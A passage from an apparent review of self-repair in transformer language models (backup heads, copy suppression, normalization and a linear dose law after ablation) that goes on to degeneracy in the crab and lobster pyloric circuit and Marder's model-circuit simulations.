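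Some of the repair by neurons is not anti-erasure. In three of the four models, the neurons with the largest restoring effects typically lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model. In Llama-7B only the top neuron did this, so most of the others on its list were not restoring the output by lowering that logit less than before.

### Normalization

In Pythia, only normalization can compensate for the loss of a last-layer head. Rushing and Nanda derived how much it restores in this case.

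Let r be the final residual stream, L the output direction of the correct token, and S the size by which the model divides. The intact logit is

logit = (r · L) / S

The ablation changes the head's output by ΔH, so the stream becomes r + ΔH and its size becomes S′. The new logit is

logit′ = ((r + ΔH) · L) / S′ = (S/S′) × [(r · L)/S + (ΔH · L)/S]

Inside the square brackets, (r · L)/S is the intact logit. The other term, (ΔH · L)/S, is the direct effect DE, which by definition uses the intact size S. Subtracting the intact logit from the new one gives the total effect:

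TE = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × DE

If the ablation does not change the size of the stream, S/S′ is 1 and the total effect equals the direct effect. If the ablation makes the stream smaller, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the model amplifies every remaining logit.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a correct token's logit of 15, ablating it gives DE = −0.5. If the stream also shrinks so that S/S′ = 1.02, rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the original logit, but the loss of the head's contribution grows to 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so normalization makes up 0.29, nearly three fifths of the loss.

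A 2% change in the size of the stream has such a large effect because it rescales the whole logit, while the head supplied only a small part of it. With the same ratio, ablating a head that contributed about 0.29 would leave the logit unchanged, and ablating a head that contributed less would raise it. Zero ablation can therefore increase a token's logit even when the ablated head had contributed positively to it.

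The stream usually shrinks because a head that predicts the right token tends to write in the same direction as the other parts that predict it. For instance, if the rest of the stream has length 98 and the head adds a vector of length 2 in the same direction, the total length is 100. The head's output on an unrelated text would probably not line up with the rest. If that output also has length 2 but is at right angles to the rest, the total length is √(98² + 2²), or about 98.02, and S/S′ is about 1.02.

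Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio S/S′ for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They chose this head because it shows the phenomenon well.

Normalization multiplies all the centred logits by the same factor, which changes the gaps between them but not their order. It therefore cannot return the correct token to first place after an ablation has displaced it. If a wrong token now ranks first, a smaller residual stream raises that token's probability. Any rise in the correct token's logit still counts as self-repair, because the usual measure tracks only that logit.

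Rushing and Nanda estimated normalization's overall contribution by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers and attributing the rest of the self-repair to normalization. Across many layers and models, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect, again measured on that head's top 2% of tokens.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* advises treating its estimate of how much normalization restores as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than as a precise measurement. The average counts any value below 0% as 0% and any value above 100% as 100%, so that extreme percentages don't distort it. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalization restores 30% of the head's direct effect on every token, or that it restores more than the whole direct effect on 30% of tokens and nothing on the rest. The paper also describes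 the figure in places as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 logit, total self-repair is 0.5 and normalization supplies 0.3, then normalization makes up 30% of the direct effect but 60% of the self-repair.

Newer experiments suggest that normalization contributes much less in other settings. When Gong and colleagues repeated their name-task experiment with normalization frozen at its intact values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, so rescaling does not explain why they take over. On the true-or-false task, Ahmad and colleagues studied three neurons, one in each of three models, and calculated that normalization could account for at most 4.5% of their response. In half the cases, it would have changed the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction. All three neurons also switched from opposing the right verdict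 to supporting it as the disturbance grew, which rescaling cannot cause.

These results do not contradict the 30% figure, because Ahmad and colleagues used a different ablation. They inverted the signal of one or two neurons instead of replacing a head's output with its output on unrelated text. An inverted signal can be as large as the original, so the stream doesn't have to shrink, and in two of the models it grew on true statements. How much normalization restores depends on the kind of ablation, because different ablations change the size of the stream differently.

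### Which mechanisms replace the lost function

The percentages for these mechanisms cannot be added together. The 39% for copy suppression is a share of the changes in the components after the name movers, on one task in GPT-2 small. The 30% for normalization is a capped share of a head's direct effect, on selected tokens of ordinary text in several models. No experiment has yet measured how much each of the four mechanisms contributes to self-repair in the same model on the same texts.

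The mechanisms also differ in what they restore. Only the backup heads do the job of the missing part. Copy suppression and anti-erasure restore some of the logit because a part that was reducing it now reduces it less, and normalization scales up what remains from the other parts.

| Mechanism | In the intact model | After the ablation | Does it perform the lost function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | attend less to a name that an earlier head has already copied | attend more to the name and copy it | yes, in part |
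| Copy suppression | lowers the logit of a predicted word that already appears in the text | attends less to the word and lowers its logit less | no, it opposes the prediction less |
| Anti-erasure neurons | lower a logit that an earlier part raises | lower it less | no, they oppose the earlier part less |
| Normalization | divides the residual stream by its size | divides by a smaller number, which enlarges all remaining logits | no, it only rescales what remains |

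## Does ablation trigger a repair, or release an opposition already at work?

In ordinary use, a transformer never loses a head or a layer partway through a run, so training has no obvious reason to prepare it for such a loss. McGrath and colleagues remark that protection against it looks like a waste of parameters. To solve this puzzle, some researchers look for a benefit that spare parts might bring during training. Others argue that later parts respond to earlier ones all the time, and that an ablation only makes this response visible, without drawing on anything held in reserve.

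### Why a model might withstand damage it never meets

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout had produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A network that loses random units at each training step would benefit from having substitutes. McGrath and colleagues say their work disproves this hypothesis, because the Chinchilla model they studied showed compensation despite being trained without dropout or the related methods that skip whole layers at random. Their result is evidence against the hypothesis and shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, but dropout may still strengthen self-repair in models such as GPT-2 small. Testing this would require training two copies of the same model, one with dropout and one without.

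McGrath and colleagues conjecture that self-repair may result from what they call "natural dropout". Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a network, changes the weights a little at every step to reduce the prediction error. Some of these steps may accidentally break a component, and the network would lose less accuracy if other parts compensated. Self-repair would then be useful only during training. If this is right, copies of a model saved at close intervals during training should sometimes show one head failing while a later head's contribution rises. McGrath and colleagues present no such evidence and stress that the idea needs further research.

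Rushing and Nanda discuss a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional guess at the next token, and each layer updates that guess to reduce its error. For one task, they suggest that a later head copies a name if the first capable head has not done so, which is an instance of this idea. Self-repair would be a by-product of how the model computes, and explaining it would not require a special benefit.

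This hypothesis fits the occasional name copying by backup heads in the intact model. It also fits the findings that the logit of the right token builds up over many layers and that a model can stay fairly accurate without its last layer. Rushing and Nanda list evidence against the hypothesis too, including the induction heads, which seem to have no substitutes, and the four heads that steer the name movers. They conclude that many heads may not work iteratively. The hypothesis therefore explains why a model can replace a lost name mover, but it doesn't predict which tasks several layers share.

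Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that models repaired themselves intentionally. Their normalization result made them more cautious, because repair that comes from dividing by a smaller number is a side effect of arithmetic. An ablation can also put the network into a state that no text would produce, and training never shaped the model's response to such states. They suspect that many other cases of self-repair may be side effects too. Ahmad and colleagues go further and argue that self-repair happens only because later parts of the intact model already oppose the ablated part.

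### The dose law

To tell parts that switch on from parts that respond in proportion, Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal by degrees. They used the true-or-false task, in which one or two neurons, which they call the core, carry just over half of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. They set the core's activation to chosen values and expressed each value as a dose:

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

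Here v is the value the experimenter chooses, m is the midpoint between the neuron's normal values on the statement and on its partner, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. On the true statement, m is 3 and Δ is −4. Leaving the neuron at 5 gives a dose of +1, setting it to 3 gives 0, and setting it to 1 gives −1, which fully inverts the signal. Zero ablation gives a dose of −1.5, which is more than a full inversion.

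Ahmad and colleagues next chose which later parts to observe by searching the weights for neurons and pieces of attention-head output that strongly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". They fixed this list before running any doses, and 81 of the parts on it come after the core in the four models.

To measure what a part does at a given dose, they held the core at that dose and replaced the part's activation with its value on the partner statement. The partner run had the mirror-image dose. If the margin fell, the part had been supporting the right verdict, and its contribution E is positive. If the margin rose, the part had been opposing the right verdict, and E is negative. They found that between λ = +1 and λ = −1, the contribution lies close to a straight line:

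E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the part's contribution when the core carries no signal about the verdict. The slope γ measures how strongly the part's contribution depends on that signal. Ahmad and colleagues call a part with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

The following invented part has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5.

| Dose λ | Core's signal | Contribution E | What the part does |
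|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | intact | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 | opposes the right verdict |
| +0.5 | halved | 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25 | opposes it weakly |
| 0 | removed | 0.5 | supports it |
| −1 | inverted | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 | supports it strongly |

The part follows the same rule throughout, and nothing switches on when it passes from opposing to supporting at λ = 1/3. An ordinary ablation compares the intact state with only one damaged state. If it happens to remove the signal exactly, the experimenter sees a harmful part become helpful, as if a reserve had taken over.

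### How well the law fits

Of the 81 parts, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. All 18 in Llama were counterweights, while Mistral had 11 counterweights and 8 relays. These proportions depend on how Ahmad and colleagues chose the parts, so they do not apply to the network as a whole.

The abstract's count of 68 parts that follow the law is based on a test of the slope alone, which did not require the points to lie near a line. For a few of the 68, a single line for true and false statements together explained less than a tenth of the variation. Giving true and false statements separate constants but a shared slope fits much better, explaining 82 to 91% of the variation for the median part, depending on the model. Of the 13 parts that failed the test, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold.

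Ahmad and colleagues also tested each line, which they had fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, on new doses of +0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9% of the part's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91% of the variation at the new doses. But those doses lie between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve would fit well. Joining the neighbouring measurements cut the squared error to about a quarter of the line's, and adding a quadratic term cut it to about a sixth. The true response therefore bends slightly, but this matters little for the choice between the two readings, because a gentle bend is still unlike a part that stays at rest and then switches on.

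Beyond full inversion, the response levels off and the law fails. This limits what one can conclude from parts that change from opposing the verdict to supporting it. In Gemma, the strongest counterweight opposed the right verdict by 2.1 logits in the intact model, summed over true and false statements, and supported it by 1.1 at full inversion. Qwen's strongest counterweight opposed it by 5.7 logits in the intact model and still opposed it by 1.0 at full inversion. It supported the verdict only when the core's activations were more extreme than they naturally get. Ahmad and colleagues found a change of sign in 53 parts, including relays that went from supporting the verdict to opposing it, but 32 of these changes occurred only beyond full inversion.

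The better the core's output aligned with what a part's weights read from the residual stream, the steeper that part's slope tended to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This shows that the response follows connections learned in training, but it does not rule out a switch, because a switch would also have to be learned and stored in the weights. The alignment also correlated about as well with the parts' contributions in the intact model as it did with the slopes.

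These couplings were present before the training that turns a language model into an assistant, since the same parts responded in the same direction in the earlier versions of all four models. Before that training, Gemma's strongest counterweight went from −1.0 logits in the intact model to +3.8 at the most extreme dose, compared with −2.2 to +4.0 afterward.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from two name movers over 300 pairs of sentences. They counted a head as following the law if its response was approximately linear and its slope was reliable. Of the ten later heads that this signal can reach, seven met both criteria, all with negative slopes. Two backup heads hardly responded. The response of the remaining head, L11H10, is nearly linear only when the experimenters also control L10H7.

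The true-or-false results come from a single answer token on one kind of task, in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

### Two meanings of "counterweight"

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation recruits nothing and only releases an existing coupling. The conclusion is stronger than it needs to be because their definition of a counterweight covers parts that behave differently. A negative slope means that a part's contribution rises as the core's signal falls. After ablation, the part may lower the right answer's logit less than before, or it may raise that logit more.

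Their list contains both cases. One direction in the output of a Mistral attention head has a fitted constant of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08, so it supports the right verdict by about 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 when the core's signal is gone. It counts as a counterweight, although it never opposed the verdict. Similarly, the eight backup heads in GPT-2 small together favoured the right name in the intact model and favoured it more after the knockout. Their extra contribution may well grow smoothly as the name movers weaken, but it cannot come from the release of an opposition to that name.

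Even for parts that do oppose the verdict, removing the core's signal eliminates only some of the opposition. The fitted line for Qwen's strongest counterweight has a constant of −1.79 and a slope of −1.16 per class of statement, so the part opposes the verdict by 2.95 when the core is intact and by 1.79 when the core's signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues could calculate the core's share of the intact contribution for 47 parts, and the median was 39%. The rest depends on other inputs, so it remains after the core is ablated.

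### How much is release, and how much is extra support?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divide self-repair into amounts that add up exactly. They studied the name task because they wanted to know why compressing a model sometimes does little harm. They set the output of the heads that retrieve the right name to zero, in order of how much each contributes directly to the logit difference. They then used the identity

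H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablated heads lose, and H is the actual fall in the logit difference. R, the release, is the change in the contribution of the copy-suppression heads. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers. N is the remainder, which comes from the final normalization. H would equal D if no later component responded and the normalization stayed fixed, so the total repair is D − H = R + B + N.

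In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, ablating ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Releasing suppression supplied 0.32 of this and other parts supplied 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for normalization. When Gupta and colleagues ablated twenty heads or more, other parts contributed at least twice as much as release did. This is partly because the copy-suppression heads lower the logit difference by only 0.41 in the intact model. Ten ablations already release most of that, so repair of heavier damage has to come mainly from elsewhere.

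This result seems to contradict Ahmad and colleagues, but the two studies classify changes differently. Gupta and colleagues count a change as release only if it comes from a head that passes a test for copy suppression. An MLP neuron that opposes the right name less after the ablation therefore contributes to B, as does a backup head that copies the name more. Gupta and colleagues call B the "backup response", but B doesn't measure how much of the change comes from parts that do the lost job. Ahmad and colleagues would call both the neuron and the head counterweights if their contributions rose as the signal fell.

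The shares also differ greatly between models. Gupta and colleagues compared models from the Pythia family, all trained on the same text in the same order. They ablated enough in each model to remove roughly 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured the response on 2,000 new sentences. All numbers in the table are in logits.

| Pythia model | Contribution lost (D) | Release (R) | Other heads | MLP layers | Normalization (N) | Fall in logit difference (H) |
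|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The 410M model recovered mostly through release and the 1B model almost entirely through other heads. Both ended up slightly better at the task than before the ablation. The 12B model recovered less than a third of what it lost. Self-repair on this task became weaker as the models grew, although even the 12B model is far smaller than a frontier model.

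Even within one model, the shares depend on which parts are free to respond. In the 1B model, a single head accounted for at least 90% of the other heads' positive response. Gupta and colleagues held that head at its intact output, which should have removed about a logit of repair, but the harm rose by only 0.10. When they also held the copy-suppression heads, the harm rose to 0.82, about the full loss. The copy-suppression heads had contributed nothing to the original repair, but apparently made up for most of the loss when the other head could not. A figure for release therefore describes one response and does not show how much those heads could have released.

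A different intervention suggests that copy-suppression heads and backup heads respond to different things. Gupta and colleagues removed the retrieval heads' output only from the input of selected later heads, leaving it available to the rest of the network. The copy-suppression heads still raised their contribution, but that of the backup heads, which had responded to the full ablation, hardly changed or fell slightly. The backup heads seem to respond mainly to changes that reach them through other parts of the network. Their response could still be proportional, but the alignment between two parts' weights would not show it.

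### Why the opposition is there

If much of self-repair comes from lifting opposition that was already there, the question is why some parts of a model work against the answer, rather than why a model would have a mechanism for handling damage. Gupta and colleagues propose that suppression corrects an overshoot. They calculated the logit difference that the model would produce if it stopped after each layer. In the four smaller Pythia models, this difference rose above its final value and then fell. In the two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, it was highest at the end. Suppression was also stronger in the smaller models, lowering the logit difference by 1.1 at 410M parameters and 0.2 at 12B. Larger models may form the answer more accurately, so they need less correction and have less suppression for an ablation to lift.

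Gupta and colleagues examined four of the models at several points in training to see whether overshoot and suppression develop together. The two broadly rose and fell together, but the researchers did not manipulate either one during training, so the pattern cannot show that suppression develops to correct the overshoot. The overshoot also depends on how one measures the answer, and it disappears from the average when one compares the right name with all other tokens in the vocabulary instead of with the wrong name.

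### Why estimates of normalization differ

Normalization repairs an output without any component responding, so it is neither a triggered repair nor a released opposition, and an experiment has to separate it from both. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it accounts for around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that it accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in a later neuron's contribution, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. The 4.5% comes from the most extreme dose, and the largest share at full inversion was 0.6%.

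The interventions also affect the size of the residual stream differently. If h is the residual stream, w the direction in which a neuron writes, and δ the change in its activation, the squared size of the new stream is

‖h + δw‖² = ‖h‖² + 2δ(h · w) + δ²‖w‖²

Suppose the stream has length 100 and its component along w is 10, all of it from this neuron. Deleting the neuron's output reduces the length to 99.5. Inverting the output changes the component to −10, so the length is 100 again. A stronger inversion, to −30, increases the length to about 104, and normalization then shrinks every logit instead of enlarging it as it does after deletion. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters in deletion experiments and recommend holding it fixed.

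The choice of output also explains part of the gap. Rushing and Nanda track the logit of one token, which can be large, while Ahmad and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues measure logit differences. In the earlier example, enlarging all logits by 2% added 0.30 to a logit of 15, but would add only 0.08 to a difference of 4 between two names. Gupta and colleagues provide a useful comparison because they deleted signals, as Rushing and Nanda did, but measured a difference. At the damage shown in the table, normalization restored between 1% and 15% of the lost contribution across the six Pythia models.

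### An experiment that would separate the readings

The evidence suggests that the response was already in place before ablation, rather than switched on by it, at least for the parts that Ahmad and colleagues tested. It doesn't show that the response is only the removal of opposition. An experiment would have to test the shape and sign of the response separately.

One could test whether backup heads respond in proportion to the loss or only past a threshold by weakening all three name movers in GPT-2 small together, with most of the doses close to the intact state. Ahmad and colleagues varied only two of the three, and their first step went from +1 to +0.5. With steps that large, a backup head that responds only after, say, a fifth of the signal has gone could look almost proportional. At a dose of +0.9, the invented part with a slope of −1.5 would already have raised its contribution by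 0.15, while a part with that threshold would not have changed. The experimenter would hold normalization fixed so that a change in the size of the stream could not be mistaken for a response.

One could test the sign by splitting each part's change at zero. The invented part goes from −1.0 to +0.5 when the signal disappears, so 1.0 of its change is lifted opposition and 0.5 is new support. Applying this rule to every later head and neuron would separate lifted opposition from new support, which B combines, and would distinguish the two kinds of part called "counterweight".

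A third test needs no ablation, because the name movers write a stronger signal on some sentences than on others. If later heads already respond to that signal in the intact model, their contributions should be lower where it is stronger, by the amount that the dose experiment predicts. A match would not prove that the name movers cause the response, since an earlier component might drive both the signal and the later heads. But this test keeps the network in states that real text produces, and ablation may not.

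## How can different pyloric circuits produce the same rhythm?

Unlike self-repair, degeneracy can be seen in an undamaged system. Its best-studied case in a nervous system is the circuit in crabs and lobsters that drives the pylorus, a part of the stomach, with a repeating pattern of three bursts called the pyloric rhythm.

### The circuit

Neurons signal with spikes, which are brief pulses of voltage produced by currents flowing through ion channels in the cell's membrane. A neuron has several types of channel that open under different conditions. The conductance of a channel type is how easily it passes current, and it depends largely on how many channels of that type the cell has made. Synapses, the connections through which one neuron acts on another, also have a conductance, or strength.

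The pyloric circuit lies in the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of 26 or 27 neurons in the crab. One anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons form the pacemaker group that sets the rhythm. Electrical junctions between these three cells make them burst almost together. A burst is a rapid series of spikes followed by a pause. The other cells in the pattern are one lateral pyloric (LP) neuron and several pyloric (PY) neurons, three to five in crabs and five to eight in lobsters.

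All the chemical synapses between these cells are inhibitory, so a burst in one cell tends to silence the cells it contacts. The pacemaker group inhibits LP and PY. When its burst ends, the release from inhibition makes both fire, which is called rebound. LP fires first, then PY, and then the pacemaker group bursts again. LP and PY also inhibit each other, and LP inhibits the PD neurons.

LP starts before PY partly because the two receive different mixes of fast and slow inhibition. The AB neuron inhibits them with glutamate, whose effect here ends quickly, while the PD neurons use acetylcholine, whose effect lasts longer. LP gets strong fast inhibition and weak slow inhibition, and PY gets the reverse, so LP can fire sooner.

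Researchers can find the same cells in every animal, so they can compare the LP neuron of one crab with the LP neuron of another. In most parts of a brain, they could only compare cells of the same general type. The rhythm also continues after they remove the nervous system and place it in a dish of saline. In one experiment in *Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron*, a study of crab ganglia, the pattern repeated about every 1.6 seconds, and the cycle length varied by only 2%.

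The isolated circuit still depends on chemical signals from neighbouring ganglia. In the same experiment, cutting the nerves that carry these signals lengthened the cycle to about 2.4 seconds. In other preparations, cutting them often makes the rhythm very slow or stops it.

Different pyloric circuits produce bursts in the same order and with nearly the same relative timing, but not necessarily at the same tempo. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University recorded the rhythm from 69 crabs and found cycles from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds long, although the cycle length within a single crab varied by only about 1.5% on average. The timing of the bursts scaled with cycle length, so each burst began and ended at nearly the same fraction of the cycle in every animal.

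Some of this similarity comes from chemical signals that reach the circuit from outside. *Convergent Comodulation Reduces Interindividual Variability of Circuit Output* compares the relative timing of the bursts across crabs before and after cutting off these signals. The timing varied more between crabs without the signals, and adding neuropeptides, the small proteins that carry some of them, typically made the crabs more alike again.

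### Twenty million model circuits

In 2004, Marder's group tested how precisely a circuit's properties must be set to produce the pyloric rhythm. Their computer model had one cell for the pacemaker group, one for LP and one for all the PY neurons. Each model cell had eight membrane conductances: one for sodium channels, two for calcium channels, three for potassium channels, one for a leak and one for the h-current, an inward current that switches on when inhibition lowers the cell's voltage.

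They limited these eight conductances to the combinations found in five pacemaker cells, five LP cells and six PY cells, which they selected from a database of almost 1.7 million model neurons because they behaved like the real ones in isolation. The pacemakers, for example, had to burst by themselves every 1 to 2 seconds, and the LP and PY cells had to rebound after inhibition. Cells of one kind could still differ a good deal in their conductances. Two of the pacemakers burst every 1.61 and 1.64 seconds, although one has four times as much of a certain potassium conductance and twice as much of both calcium conductances as the other.

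The model has seven synapses. Each could have a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (nS), the unit of conductance at this scale, and the three synapses onto PY could also have a strength of 1 nS. At 0 the synapse is absent, and at 100 it almost completely controls the voltage of the receiving cell while it is active. The number of circuits follows from multiplying the options:

cells: 5 × 5 × 6 = 150

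synapses: 5⁴ × 6³ = 135,000

circuits: 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000

The researchers simulated all of them and applied two filters. A circuit was "pyloric-like" if all three cells burst regularly, LP started and stopped before PY, and there was a pause between the pacemaker's burst and LP's. To count as "pyloric", it also had to match real animals on 15 measures of timing, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst. Each measure had to be within two standard deviations of its average in 99 lobster preparations. For example, the cycle had to last between 0.95 and 2.07 seconds.

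| Stage | Circuits | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Pyloric-like | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Pyloric | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The circuits that failed did so in many ways. In some, a cell stayed silent or fired without pause. In others, the bursts were irregular, or PY burst before LP.

The model circuits that passed varied widely. Each of the 150 combinations of cells produced a pyloric rhythm with at least one set of synapses, and six of the seven synapses appeared in the passing circuits at every strength the researchers had tried. Bernard's illustration shows two model circuits from this simulation. Every conductance shown differs between the two by at least a factor of three, and the LP cell in one circuit lacks a potassium conductance that the LP cell in the other has.

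The filter for a pyloric rhythm allows cycles of quite different lengths, which alone might explain why the circuits were so diverse. To check, the group picked a fast, a medium and a slow pyloric circuit. For each, they collected all the other circuits within 10% of it on all 15 measures, and found 534, 633 and 207 matches. Even within these narrow sets, most synapses ranged from the weakest to the strongest value.

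In the model, the rhythm does constrain some properties. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nS in only 0.1% of pyloric circuits, and other researchers had already found it to be weak in real animals. The fast, medium and slow groups contained different pacemaker cells, because cycle length depends mainly on how fast the pacemaker bursts by itself.

Working circuits are harder to find than the 2.2% in the table suggests, because the researchers had chosen cells that already behaved correctly in isolation. The model also simplifies the circuit by leaving out two types of neuron and representing each cell as a single compartment with one voltage. Newer models still support the general result. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* uses a more abstract network with 15 parameters. Among its circuits with closely matched rhythms,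 seven of the parameters each spanned more than 94% of their allowed range, though the sample was too small to show how the parameters depended on one another.

Researchers have also extended the 2004 model by giving every cell a current that neuromodulators control. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes this version and finds that the rhythm tolerates changes in the synapses better than changes in the cells' own conductances. That fits the original simulation, where synapse strengths varied widely but the cells came from a pool of only 16.

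### How much real animals differ

A simulation can only show that different circuits could produce the same rhythm. To find out whether they do, researchers have to measure conductances in many animals. They can also count messenger RNA (mRNA), the copies of a gene from which a cell builds a protein, because a cell with more mRNA for a channel gene usually makes more of that channel.

Marder's group measured three potassium currents in the LP neurons of different crabs, along with the mRNA for the channels that carry them. Both varied two- to fourfold between animals. For two of the channel genes, cells with more mRNA also had a larger current. The review *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports two- to sixfold variation for many channel genes and cell types in the crab's stomach and heart ganglia.

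Measurement error does not appear to cause most of this spread. Each crab has two PD neurons. The mRNA for the h-current channel varied three- to fourfold across crabs, but the two PD neurons of any one crab had similar amounts. If error caused most of the spread, those two neurons would differ about as much as neurons from different crabs.

The strength of synapses also varies between animals. In 22 crabs, Marder's group measured the combined inhibition that the LP neuron receives and calculated how much came from the AB neuron and how much from the PD neurons. The AB part averaged 97 nS (standard deviation 32) and the PD part 57 nS (standard deviation 23).

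A conductance might vary this much because the rhythm hardly depends on it, or because other conductances vary along with it and offset its effect. The two parts of LP's inhibition suggest some offsetting. If they varied independently, their total would have a standard deviation of √(32² + 23²), or about 39 nS. The measured value was 29 nS, because crabs with a stronger AB part tended to have a weaker PD part (a correlation of −0.46). However, the researchers calculated both parts from one combined current, so any error in dividing it would raise one part and lower the other. Such errors may account for some of the correlation.

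### Conductances that vary together

*Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons* reported that mRNA levels in cells of the stomatogastric ganglion varied up to fivefold, yet the levels for certain pairs of channels were linearly correlated. In *Quantitative expression profiling of identified neurons reveals cell-specific constraints*, Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2007) measured the expression of six channel genes in six types of identified neuron and found that each type had its own set of correlated genes. The LP neurons of different crabs may therefore share certain ratios between channels, even when the amounts differ.

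According to *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity*, the earliest relationship of this kind was found in the lobster, between the h-current and the A-current, a potassium current that switches on quickly and then fades. The h-current brings the next burst forward after inhibition and the A-current delays it, so a cell with more of both can burst at about the same time as a cell with less of both.

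These correlations between conductances could be a by-product of how cells control their genes rather than something the rhythm requires. Marder's group built a population of LP models, kept only those that behaved like real LP neurons, and found no strong correlations among their conductances.

Correlated mRNA levels do not guarantee correlated currents either. Viteri, Temporal and Schulz (2024), in *Distinct Strategies Regulate Correlated Ion Channel mRNAs and Ionic Currents*, studied the lateral gastric neuron, which belongs to a neighbouring circuit and is active only some of the time. Its potassium currents were correlated while it was silent. After the researchers kept it active for eight hours, its mRNA levels were correlated instead. A study that measures only mRNA could therefore miss a correlation between the currents, or find one that the currents do not share.

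### Why not any values will do

In the 2004 simulation, a conductance could take almost any value, provided the others had suitable values. Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) examined this dependence in *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, using the same three-cell model with a little random noise added. They varied 31 parameters, covering all 24 membrane conductances and all seven synapses. Testing every combination of just five values per parameter would take 5³¹ simulations, or about 5 × 10²¹.

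They avoided this by training an artificial neural network to infer which conductances could have produced a given rhythm. They drew 18.5 million random sets of conductances, ran the model on each, and summarized its output by 18 features: 15 measures of timing like those used in 2004, and three that describe how long each cell's voltage stays high. All three cells burst in only 174,000 of the simulations, fewer than 1%. From these examples, the network learned to estimate how probable each set of conductances is, given the features of a rhythm. The researchers then gave it the features of a recording from a real crab.

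Most conductances could take a wide range of values, as in the 2004 study. Gonçalves and colleagues then drew each of the 31 conductances independently from its own range of likely values. The resulting circuits rarely produced the rhythm.

One might expect such strict dependence to appear as strong correlations between pairs of conductances, but across the working circuits nearly all these correlations were weak. A simplified case shows how both can be true. Suppose a rhythm requires n interchangeable conductances to add up to a fixed total. The variance of the total is then zero. If each conductance has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, this means

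nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ² = 0, so ρ = −1/(n − 1)

If two conductances must add up to a fixed total, their correlation is −1. With 31 conductances, the correlation between any two is about −0.03, which is too weak to detect in a few dozen crabs, even though the total is still fixed. If an experimenter could hold 29 of them constant, the other two would again have a correlation of −1, because any rise in one would require an equal fall in the other.

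Gonçalves and colleagues did the equivalent in their model. They took 500 working circuits, fixed all but two conductances in each, and calculated which values of the remaining two would preserve the rhythm. Only a narrow range of combinations did, and the correlations were much stronger than before, especially between conductances of the same cell. In all three cells, the A-current and the h-current had to rise together, as in the lobster. A weak correlation between two conductances across animals is therefore poor evidence that a circuit can tolerate a change in one of them alone.

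### Why so many combinations work

Many sets of conductances can produce the same rhythm because the rhythm has far fewer independent features than the circuit has conductances. In a regular rhythm, six numbers determine all 15 measures of timing: the length of the cycle, the lengths of the three bursts, and the starting times of LP and PY relative to PD. In the lobster recordings, for example, LP started on average 0.803 seconds after PD, and the PD burst lasted 0.582 seconds, so the gap between the two bursts had to be 0.221 seconds. Gonçalves and colleagues added three voltage features, for a total of nine independent features.

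Each requirement usually removes one degree of freedom, just as one equation usually fixes one unknown. By this rough count, nine requirements on 31 conductances would leave 22 independent ways to change the conductances together without changing the measured rhythm. A living circuit has to meet more than these nine requirements, because it must also work as neuromodulator levels change and as the sea warms. Bernard notes that the rhythm survives rising temperature in some animals but not in others.

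A circuit may or may not be able to move from one working combination to another by small steps while continuing to work. Bernard illustrates degeneracy with the numbers 2 and −2, which both have the square 4. No number between them has that square, so a system with only this parameter could not move gradually from one to the other without changing its output. A second parameter can connect them. If the requirement is x² + y² = 4, the solutions form a circle, and the system can move along it from x = 2 to x = −2 with constant output. The average of those two points, x = 0 and y = 0, gives an output of 0. For the same reason, averaging the conductances of several animals can produce a circuit that doesn't work.

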